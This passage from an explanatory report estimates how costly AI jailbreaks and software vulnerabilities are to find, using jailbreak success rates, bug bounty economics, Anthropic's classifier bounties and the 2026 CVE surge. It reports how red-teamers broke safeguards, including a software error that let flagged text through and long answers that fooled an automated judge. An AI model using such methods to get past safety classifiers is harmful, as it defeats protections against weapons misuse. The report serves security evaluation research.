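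FAR.AI's July results cover models that their developers have since replaced. For newer models, the security company Gray Swan publishes success rates instead of prices. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9% and 6.2%. Google's model was again easier to break than OpenAI's, although Gray Swan used different attacks from FAR.AI's.

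Nobody can convert these rates into a price for a universal jailbreak, because an attempt that succeeds on one request may fail on most others. An average can also hide large differences between attackers. In public competition results on the tracker, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or once in 36 attempts, but almost three quarters of the people never succeeded.

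### Attacks that adapt to the model

The leaderboard's most important limitation is that it leaves out adaptive attacks, which use a model's answers to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running a separate search for every model and request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible.

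No fixed combination was a universal jailbreak on the Sol version of GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's experts, who could see far more of the safeguards than FAR.AI could, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of their tests. A developer who relied on the leaderboard alone would have greatly overestimated how hard it was for a skilled, adaptive attacker to break these safeguards.

The automated technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 is an adaptive attack, and it cost about $330 to run against a defence that had resisted thousands of hours of human attack. That price leaves out the months its developers spent creating the method. If development costs F, each run costs v and attackers use the method n times, the average cost per use is

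F/n + v

If development cost a hypothetical $100,000, a single use would cost $100,330, while a thousand uses would average $430 each. The low running cost therefore matters most once the method is public or its owner has many targets.

The $58 figure for Grok also excludes the cost of development, because it applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and its 67 building blocks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges this and warns that the figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with those tools, not the market price of a jailbreak.

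## Bug bounty prices and payouts

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting failures or vulnerabilities. Evaluators can also put a price on breaking a system by offering a reward and seeing whether anyone claims it, instead of adding up the cost of their own attacks, as FAR.AI did. A price could also combine human time and machine time into one figure, which the Chalmers experimenters were unable to do. Hunters, the people who search for bugs for rewards, have to consider all their time and expenses when deciding whether an offer is worthwhile.

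### The cost to break a system

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already made such estimates, and the security company RSA had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system. Schechter argues that rewards could also provide these estimates for ordinary software. A company could use them to measure a competitor's product without the competitor's consent.

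Rewards can set both an upper and a lower bound on a product's cost to break. If a company offers $100 for a flaw in a competitor's product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could have bought the flaw at the same price, so Schechter concludes that the product's cost to break is at most $100. To get a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have collected the money, so the cost to break is now at least the reward.

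A company that sets a high reward from the start will overpay for easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward until somebody claims it. Bug hunters can't wait long for a higher reward, because someone else may report the same flaw first. If Alice can find a flaw with $2,000 of work and Bob needs $5,000, Alice has to claim the reward before it reaches $5,000.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that this is an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. The price then depends on the sellers as well as on the flaw. Take a hunter who has already found a flaw. The reward R rises by g dollars a day, and each day there is a small chance h that a rival reports the same flaw. Waiting another day gains g but risks losing R with probability h, so the hunter does best to report when

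R = g/h

If the reward rises by $10 a day and the daily chance of a rival's report is 1%, the hunter reports the flaw when the reward reaches $1,000. With half as many equally skilled rivals, that chance falls to 0.5% and the hunter waits until $2,000, although the flaw is just as hard to find. The hunter's search costs don't affect when to report, because that money is already spent.

### When a price reflects difficulty

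A price can estimate how hard a flaw is to find only if hunters know about the offer, expect the developer to pay, compete with one another and have no better buyer, and any of these conditions can fail.

Developers can avoid paying by falsely claiming that a report is not new, or by having an accomplice report a flaw they already knew about, which resets a reward that has grown too large. Schechter and Ozment both want a trusted third party to run the market, and Ozment would have it hold the prize money in advance. A group of hunters can also agree to hold back its reports until the reward has risen, so Ozment recommends keeping the number of hunters secret. An engineer at the company could also plant a flaw and share the reward with an outsider who reports it.

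Even among honest hunters, the effort needed to find a flaw varies widely. Someone new to a product must first learn how it works, and that effort goes unrewarded if the search fails. A hunter who already knows the product can search for the next flaw with less effort. Some people find a flaw by accident while using the product, with no extra effort.

Hunters may also sell a flaw to someone else, or report it and then sell it again before the developer repairs it. To discourage this, Ozment proposes holding back part of the reward if attackers exploit the flaw before the repair is ready. This works only if the amount held back is more than the second buyer would pay.

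### What an unclaimed reward shows

Suppose hunters value their time at w dollars an hour, need m hours on average to find a flaw, and have a chance q of being the first to report it and getting paid. They will expect to lose money unless m is below

qR/w

A researcher whose time is worth $100 an hour and who has a one-in-four chance of being paid a $20,000 reward breaks even at 50 hours of work. The reward could therefore go unclaimed even if the flaw takes only a little over 50 hours to find, or about $5,000 worth of work. Schechter's lower bound would put the cost of finding it at $20,000 or more.

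The reward will also go unclaimed if nobody looks for flaws. In one of Ozment's examples, a company's reward grows from $250 to $1,018 over 32 days without a report, and the company advertises this as evidence of security. To judge that claim, customers would need to know how many people had been searching. If hunters had spent 3,000 hours without success, the three-over-n rule would give an average search time of at least 1,000 hours under the constant-hazard model, whatever the size of the reward.

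A claimed reward can understate the cost of finding a flaw. If a thousand people each do $1,000 worth of searching and one of them collects a $20,000 reward, the search as a whole costs $1 million. Schechter's definition uses the expected cost, which can be higher than the reward even when someone claims it.

Rewards also have a practical upper limit. A developer who advertises security worth $20,000 has to pay that amount for every new flaw anyone reports. Ozment expects a surge of reports just after a product's release, when customers start using it in ways the testers never tried.

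### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs that hunters found in the 18 months before the change with those found in the six months after. Because most reports do not lead to a confirmed vulnerability, the paper counts only distinct vulnerabilities that Google's engineers had confirmed, which came to 957 from 487 hunters.

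Finds rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. To measure how strongly hunters responded, Wang and colleagues calculated the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means finds increase in proportion to payments.

| Type of bug | Finds per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
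|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 and 48.3 | $1,507 and $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptionally good reports) | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier (most sensitive systems) | About 0.3 and 3.3 | More than doubled | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The interval for the top tier is so wide because it is based on only about two dozen bugs. Before the change, hunters found roughly one top-tier bug every three months, so finding a few more or fewer would have changed the percentage increase a lot.

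It is also uncertain how much of the overall rise the rewards caused. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and estimated it at 10 bugs a month, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The evidence for a jump was stronger for top-tier bugs. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which made up about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared, although top-tier and high-merit finds still rose. Google had opened a separate cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. A large grant in December drew some of the best hunters away from the rest of the main programme.

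The average payment is an imperfect measure of price. In two other Google programmes, it rose by 76% even though the posted rewards did not change, presumably because hunters sent in more valuable bugs. Some of the increase in the main programme could have the same cause.

Even if all the elasticities were exact, nobody could use them to convert a price into a level of difficulty. By these figures, doubling the number of finds takes a 14% increase in payment for top-tier bugs, 75% for high-merit bugs and more than 400% for high-severity bugs, and one bug can belong to all three categories. If a company doubled its payments, an evaluator would have to expect anything from 24% more finds to eight times as many, depending on the category.

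Who searched for bugs and where they searched changed during 2024, but the software itself did not change significantly, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The number of new hunters stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers found far more bugs than newcomers usually do. Established hunters also found more top-tier bugs, while the share of bugs in a less sensitive tier fell by half. Someone who judged Google's security by the number of serious bugs found each month would have thought it got much worse in July 2024.

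Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals look for bugs where the rewards are high, while incidental hunters come across a bug and report it if the reward is worth the trouble. A higher reward has little effect on incidental hunters, so the price of the bugs they report is a poor measure of how hard those bugs were to find.

### Why hunters leave old programmes

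The number of reports to a bounty programme usually falls over time. Under Schechter's method, that would be a sign that the remaining flaws cost more to find than the reward pays. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, and found another reason for the decline.

They ranked each hunter's finds within a programme and fitted power laws to the results. The chance of reaching the k-th find fell in proportion to k^(−1.85), while the total reward earned by then rose in proportion to k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff of

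k^1.40 × k^(−1.85) = k^(−0.45)

Within a single programme, a hunter's total reward grows 25-fold between the first bug found and the tenth, but the chance of getting that far falls to 1.4% of its initial value, so the expected payoff falls by almost two thirds. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19, where k is the number of bugs found. Hunters do better by moving to another programme than by searching the same one more deeply.

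Bug hunters do seem to move on to newer programmes. In a month when HackerOne launched an additional programme, each existing one received about 1.2 fewer reports, according to the simplest of the study's statistical models. On average, a programme's weekly finds fell in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so they dropped to 40% of their earlier level each time t grew tenfold. Brady and colleagues' k/t law would predict a drop to 10%. The comparison is loose, because their law uses testing time and HackerOne's records only show calendar time.

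Maillart and colleagues could not observe how long anyone had searched. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether reports have stopped because the remaining flaws are hard to find or because the hunters are busy elsewhere. Twice as many hunters in a programme found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for Brady and colleagues' view that each new tester brings different skills and habits, and they recommend recruiting new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones. A reward that a hundred hunters have failed to claim may therefore still be easy for the next one to claim.

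### Buyers who pay to use a flaw

Hunters can also sell to *exploit brokers*, who buy working attacks and pass them on to clients such as governments. Wang and colleagues report that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but only for a much narrower range of flaws. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes three markets. White-market buyers pay the least and make sure the developer hears about the flaw. Grey-market buyers are private companies, brokers or governments, and they keep the flaw secret from everyone but their clients. Black-market buyers are criminals.

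Brian Gorenc of the Zero Day Initiative, a white-market buyer, told The Register that governments pay so much because $100,000 for a good exploit is little to a buyer that fires missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such a price reflects what the buyer can do with the flaw, which depends on how many targets use the software and how long the flaw stays secret. If two flaws each take 100 hours to find, the one in a popular phone may sell for a hundred times as much as the one in an obscure printer.

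Broker prices therefore can't replace bounty prices as a measure of difficulty, but they can make an unclaimed bounty useless as evidence that flaws are hard to find. If a developer offers $100,000 and a broker offers $1 million, a hunter who spends $50,000 finding a flaw may well sell it to the broker. The developer's bounty then stays unclaimed even though the flaw cost only half that amount to find. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* compares government purchases of flaws with bounties and favours bounties, partly because hunters and organisations can easily take part in them.

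### Anthropic's first tests of its classifiers

AI companies have used bounties to test safeguards since at least 2024, and Anthropic has published the most detail. It trains filters called *constitutional classifiers* to block forbidden content in conversations, using examples generated from a written list of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

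Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them took an active part. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would. In nine reports, the model answered more than six questions at that level of detail. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it also rewarded partial successes.

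Sharma and colleagues had to estimate the hours from usage logs. They divided time into fixed periods, counted the periods in which each person used the system, and calibrated the totals against participants' survey answers. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this figure may be too high because people may have overstated their hours.

The hours spent are more informative than the unclaimed prize. For someone who values their time at $50 an hour, $15,000 pays for 300 hours, so the unclaimed prize alone suggests that finding a universal jailbreak would take longer than that. Participants spent 4,720 hours without a success, so by the three-over-n rule, the average time to find one is at least 1,570 hours for this group.

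Two details of the test weaken even that result. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, so much of its strength came from blocking harmless requests. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had succeeded because a software error let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which makes sense if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but the hunter who submitted it had broken the system by Schechter's definition.

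Hunters also exploited the payment rules. The most successful reports often relied on very long answers, which scored well because they happened to contain many of the details the automated judge checked for. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If the judge's scoring rewards the wrong thing, the bounty measures only the cost of satisfying the judge.

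### One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

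The obvious estimate of the average effort needed for a universal jailbreak is 3,700 hours, but one success leaves it very uncertain. Under the constant-hazard model, the number of successes in a fixed total of hours has a Poisson distribution. If the true average were 664 hours, the public would have found 5.57 universal jailbreaks on average, and there would have been only a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. If it were 146,000 hours, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of finding any. The 95% interval is therefore

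3,700/5.57 ≤ m ≤ 3,700/0.0253

or about 660 to 146,000 hours.

The estimate also depends on which successes count. Including the borderline jailbreak gives an average of 1,850 hours, with an interval of 510 to 15,300. Counting everyone who got past all eight questions gives 925 hours, with an interval of 360 to 3,400.

The hazard was probably not constant, either. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. With a constant hazard and effort spread evenly over the week, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Participants had to answer the questions one after another and could learn from their failures, so their chances probably improved during the week. Anthropic also didn't announce its prizes until the third day, which may have brought in more skilled people or persuaded others to keep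 going.

A more serious problem is that the 3,700 hours came from people of very unequal ability. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each. Suppose five of them were experts who needed 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the rest had no chance of finding one. The five would have spent about 55 hours in total and found about one jailbreak. The pooled figure would then be 3,700 hours per jailbreak, 74 times what an expert needs. The five experts would have found about 74 jailbreaks if they had worked all 3,700 hours, while a group made up only of beginners would have found none in the same time.

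Attackers' ability seems to be very uneven, since most participants in the public competitions on Gray Swan's tracker never succeeded. An organiser can therefore make a system look stronger by advertising more widely, because each additional beginner adds hours but hardly any successes. Publishing each participant's hours and results separately would be more useful, as it would let readers see how long the best attackers took.

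The payouts do not reflect the cost of the work, either. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about $15 per hour of the public's time, and the $95,000 in the earlier test to about $20. If the participants' time was worth $100 an hour, the demonstration used $370,000 of labour. People may have taken part out of curiosity, for their reputation or because they overestimated their chances. Schechter assumes that hunters stop when they expect to lose money, but many of these people evidently did not.

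Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated judge immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and block new attacks after seeing them.

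### Larger rewards and stronger classifiers

Anthropic kept running private bounties. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes one that ended in May 2025, when its participants moved to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4. Some of the hunters testing the later systems therefore already had experience with the earlier ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that Anthropic tested through bug bounties with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it gets such answers to all eight.

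| System | Queries from hunters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

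The rate of finds fell by a factor of 3.7 from the first system to the last, but the rate for the last system is based on a single find. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, there would have been a 15% chance that hunters made at most one of their 14 finds in the last system. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.56 to 157, so the bounty results alone do not show that the last system was harder to break.

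Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave hunters practice questions. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Hunters with partial attacks then had less reason to report them, which could lower the count of high-risk vulnerabilities without any change in the classifiers. The larger prize and the practice questions would tend to raise the count.

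The published search times are also hard to compare. Hunters reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks in the first system. The only universal jailbreak in the second system took 100 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took its finder 30 hours, but hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total.

Cunningham and colleagues note that one system's minimum discovery time of 30 hours was the longest of the four. This is weak evidence that the system is strong. Under the constant-hazard model, the fastest of 13 searches takes on average a thirteenth as long as a typical search, so a system with one find will usually have a longer minimum than an equally strong system with 13.

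The third system shows most clearly how an unclaimed reward can mislead. Hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody won the full $35,000. Yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those experts may have spent more than $35,000, in which case Schechter's lower bound would still be correct. But a developer would have been wrong to treat the bounty as a search by everyone capable of breaking the system, since some of the most capable people were not taking part.

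### AI-written reports and AI bug-finding

AI has changed bounty programmes since Google raised its rewards. Wang and colleagues ended their main study in December 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI. In 2025 hunters began to use AI widely to write reports, and programmes received large numbers of worthless ones, known as "slop". Wang and colleagues describe the extra work for reviewers as critical in some cases. Other companies raised their rewards substantially that year and opened new programmes for AI products. Google's programme continued to receive more bugs through September 2025, but Wang and colleagues could not separate the effect of its higher rewards from the other changes.

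Invalid reports raise the developer's cost per valid bug without changing the reward. If reviewing a report costs $100, the reward is $1,000 and one report in five is valid, each valid bug costs the developer $1,500. If only one report in 50 is valid, each valid bug costs $6,000. The developer may then cut rewards or close the programme, and the number of reports will fall for reasons unrelated to security.

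Schechter suggested charging hunters a small fee for each report to discourage frivolous ones. With a $50 fee, a hunter whose reports are valid half the time pays $100 in fees for each $1,000 reward. Someone who submits AI-written reports, of which one in 50 is valid, pays $2,500 per reward and loses money. But the fee would also deter people who find a single bug by accident, and with fewer hunters, an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of reliability. Invitation-only programmes such as Anthropic's have the same drawback.

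AI tools that find real bugs affect the measure more directly, because they reduce the cost of searching. Suppose a specialist needs 100 hours to find a flaw, at $100 an hour. A $5,000 reward could go unclaimed for years because the search costs $10,000. If an AI tool can then find the flaw for $500, someone will soon claim the reward, even though the developer hasn't changed the code. UK AISI's $330 automated attack has already cut the cost of some jailbreaks. Unclaimed rewards from before and after such a change are not comparable. To compare two systems by their rewards, an evaluator would need to keep both offers open at the same time, to the same hunters with the same tools.

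## Vulnerability records as a test of the growth curves

Public databases hold decades of records of software *vulnerabilities*, faults that an attacker could exploit. Researchers can use these records to check whether years of searching make a program measurably harder to break, as reliability growth models predict.

### Two studies with opposite answers

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, wanted to know whether the search for vulnerabilities does any good. Publishing a vulnerability also tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install the repair. Publishing therefore reduces the total harm only if

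p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the same vulnerability, C₁ is the cost of secret attacks before publication, and C₂ is the cost of attacks after it. If a program has so many vulnerabilities that searching hardly reduces the supply, p is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good.

Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to follow four releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If searchers were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, reports should have become rarer as each release aged. Rescorla fitted a straight line and a Goel-Okumoto curve to the reports for each release and found no significant decline with either. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Fitting all the data together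 gave a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla thought this exaggerated the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not have any five-year-old vulnerabilities by 2003.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusually high priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities back through the code's history to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

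| | Rescorla | Ozment and Schechter |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Many programs, four releases in detail | OpenBSD |
| Vulnerabilities | 1,391 with a usable starting date | 140, including 87 old ones |
| Starting date | Earliest affected version in the database | Version that introduced the faulty code |
| Data end | May 2003 | November 2005 |
| Result | Little sign of a decline | Significant decline |

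Both studies used the *Laplace test*, which compares the average date of the reports with the midpoint of the study. If n reports arrive at a constant rate over a period T, their average date should be near the midpoint, with a standard error of

T/√(12n)

For 87 reports over 7.5 years, the standard error of the average report date is 85 days, so a decline is significant only if that average falls at least 166 days before the midpoint of that period. Based on Ozment and Schechter's counts for each version, the average falls about 250 days before the midpoint.

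Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven growth models, checking both the fit and the forecasts of each next report. Only the Musa-Okumoto model passed both checks. They used it to estimate that reports of old vulnerabilities had slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and that searchers had found 67.6% of these vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 to find. The percentage is hard to interpret because the model sets no limit on the total number of vulnerabilities. Extending the fitted curve for another 7.5 years gives about 50 more reports, which is already more than the 42 supposedly left, with others still to come.

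The length of a study can change its result. Searchers reported 22 of OpenBSD's old vulnerabilities in the first 18 months and 29 in the next 18, so a three-year study would have found no decline. Rescorla had only about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. Even if the underlying rate of reports for FreeBSD's 39 vulnerabilities had halved midway through that period, a simple comparison of the two halves would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the drop.

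That doesn't explain the results for Windows NT and Solaris, which each had almost seven years of data and more than 100 vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter point out that ICAT often left out older affected versions, which made vulnerabilities look newer than they were. But missing late reports about an old release would create a false decline, and Rescorla found no decline. Both studies may be right about the software they examined, since OpenBSD's developers worked harder than most to find and remove vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

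### S-shaped discovery curves

Reports about a new program often start slowly. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, call this early period a honeymoon. In 2005 the computer scientists Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed a model that includes it. If V is the number of vulnerabilities found so far and B is the total, the rate of discovery is

dV/dt = AV(B − V)

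The factor V represents searchers' growing attention and experience, and B − V represents the shrinking supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities. With B at 100 and A at 0.001 per month, searchers find about 0.5 vulnerabilities per month once they have found 5. The rate rises to 2.5 per month at 50 found and falls back to about 0.5 at 95. The total number found follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at B.

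In the model, reports slow down late because few vulnerabilities are left, but they would also slow down if searchers moved on to a newer product. Alhazmi and Malaiya recognised this problem and proposed a second model, which replaces calendar time with the number of people using the software. This works better for a program whose popularity changes, but it still doesn't count the hours anyone spent searching.

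Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen tested in 2014 how well such models forecast vulnerabilities in web browsers. A straight line gave the best forecasts for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and S-shaped models did better after that. A developer therefore gains little from a more complex model in the first year, when a forecast would be most useful.

### Nobody recorded the effort

All these studies measure the rate of reports in calendar time, but testing the growth curves requires the rate per unit of search effort. Ozment and Schechter write that vulnerability reports do not include how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. If people spent half as much time searching OpenBSD's old code in the second half of the study as in the first, each hour of searching produced about as many reports as before, even though the total fell from 58 to 28.

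Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also the quantity under study. The overall number of reports was fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but effort on any one program could still have changed. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tried counting the people who repaired vulnerabilities. For Mozilla and Tomcat, this number rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. That would fit a constant yield per person, but a large increase in reports could also lead a project to assign more people to repairs.

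Browser data show how much correcting for effort can matter. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses *rediscovery*, in which a second hunter independently reports a known vulnerability, to estimate how hard vulnerabilities are to find.

| Chromium release | Vulnerabilities rediscovered | Outside hunters | Average days until repair |
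|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Development | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |

The stable releases had more hunters, who also had longer to find each vulnerability. Dividing each percentage by hunters times days adjusts for this and makes the stable vulnerabilities about 20 times harder to rediscover, whereas the unadjusted percentages make them look twice as easy to find. The adjustment is crude, because not all the hunters were active at once. The same calculation for Firefox makes stable vulnerabilities about 1.4 times harder to find.

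These rediscoveries also count against an almost unlimited supply of vulnerabilities. If the supply were practically endless and every vulnerability were equally hard to find, two hunters would almost never find the same one. But Rescorla allowed that a few obvious vulnerabilities might be rediscovered while many obscure ones remain.

### When a computer does the searching

Effort is much easier to count in fuzzing, because a computer generates the inputs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They recorded crashes, known vulnerabilities and how much of each program's code the inputs reached.

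Böhme and Falk define a machine as a fixed number of inputs per minute. They rescaled the times from their experiments instead of running larger groups of machines, so a discovery after 80 minutes on one machine counts as a discovery after 10 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share their findings instantly and waste no effort.

Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities. With 512 machines, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines added only about as many new vulnerabilities as the previous doubling. Böhme and Falk imagine that 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs in a company's software and that 2.5 million then find five more in a month. Once the company has fixed those five, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most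 another five in the same time.

This matches the Musa-Okumoto curve, in which the number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of effort. This result is better evidence for the curve than the OpenBSD records because Böhme and Falk knew how much searching had been done. But the test set for known vulnerabilities had only 25 programs, and most experiments lasted six hours. For some programs, even exponentially more machines did not produce steady growth in the amount of code reached. A three-month run on the program libxml2 had two phases with different slopes, so a forecast from the first phase would have been too low.

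The logarithmic pattern also holds only while the fuzzer stays the same. A better search method can find vulnerabilities that the old one would have needed millions of machines to find.

### The surge of 2026

Much better tools for finding vulnerabilities came into wide use in 2026. The main public register of vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. On CVE.ICU's figures, the daily rate was 2.3 times the 2025 rate.

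Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to searches with AI. The increase was very uneven. In May, *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reported that entries for Google's Chrome browser were up 563% on the year before, and those for Mozilla's products 157%. CVE entries issued by the code-hosting site GitHub had risen by 476%.

Besides better search tools, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists the clearing of backlogs, more security notices on GitHub, and the continued growth of software as causes of the rise in CVEs. More organisations can also issue CVE numbers now, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. Staffing affects the count too, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* warns that dips often occur because people were on holiday or ill.

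The average vulnerability recorded in 2026 may also be less serious than one from earlier years. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved.

The share of entries that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, so twice as many entries means twice as many exploited vulnerabilities. Google's researchers counted a slower rise, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, which is an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Recent entries are censored observations, since attackers have had little time to exploit a vulnerability published in November.

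There were more entries than forecasters expected. In February the security association FIRST gave a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026) raised the central forecast to about 66,000 in June, after the count had run 46% above the path originally forecast. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* reports that the total passed the revised forecast in September.

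FIRST's February forecast was more useful for its wide range than for its median. If the upper half of the range followed a log-normal distribution, the mid-November total was already at about the 84th percentile. A single outcome that high is consistent with a calibrated forecast. In June, four months of new data changed the central estimate by only 11%, because past data was little help in predicting how quickly better tools would spread.

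### How a growth curve would misread the surge

The OpenBSD curve can show how a sudden increase in searching affects a growth model's forecast. Suppose developers only repair the old code, and the curve correctly describes discoveries per unit of effort. At the end of the study, the model predicts about 8 reports for the following year. If new tools then make searching ten times as productive, the same curve predicts about 66.

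After repairs to the 66 vulnerabilities reported that year, a searcher with a fixed method would find new ones about 40% less often than at the start of the year. An analyst who measured effort in calendar time would have expected only 8 reports. The 66 reports were 3.6 times the annual rate at the start of the study, so this analyst would think the program far worse than before seven years of repairs, and might conclude that the developers had become careless.

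Worse programming is also unlikely to explain most of the real surge. Suppose a tenth of a typical program's code is new each year and all code normally produces reports at the same rate. For new code alone to raise the total 2.3-fold, it would have to produce 14 times as many reports as before. Old code usually stays in use for years, and 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after 7.5 years. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST's forecasters also attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report vulnerabilities, not to a broad decline in quality.

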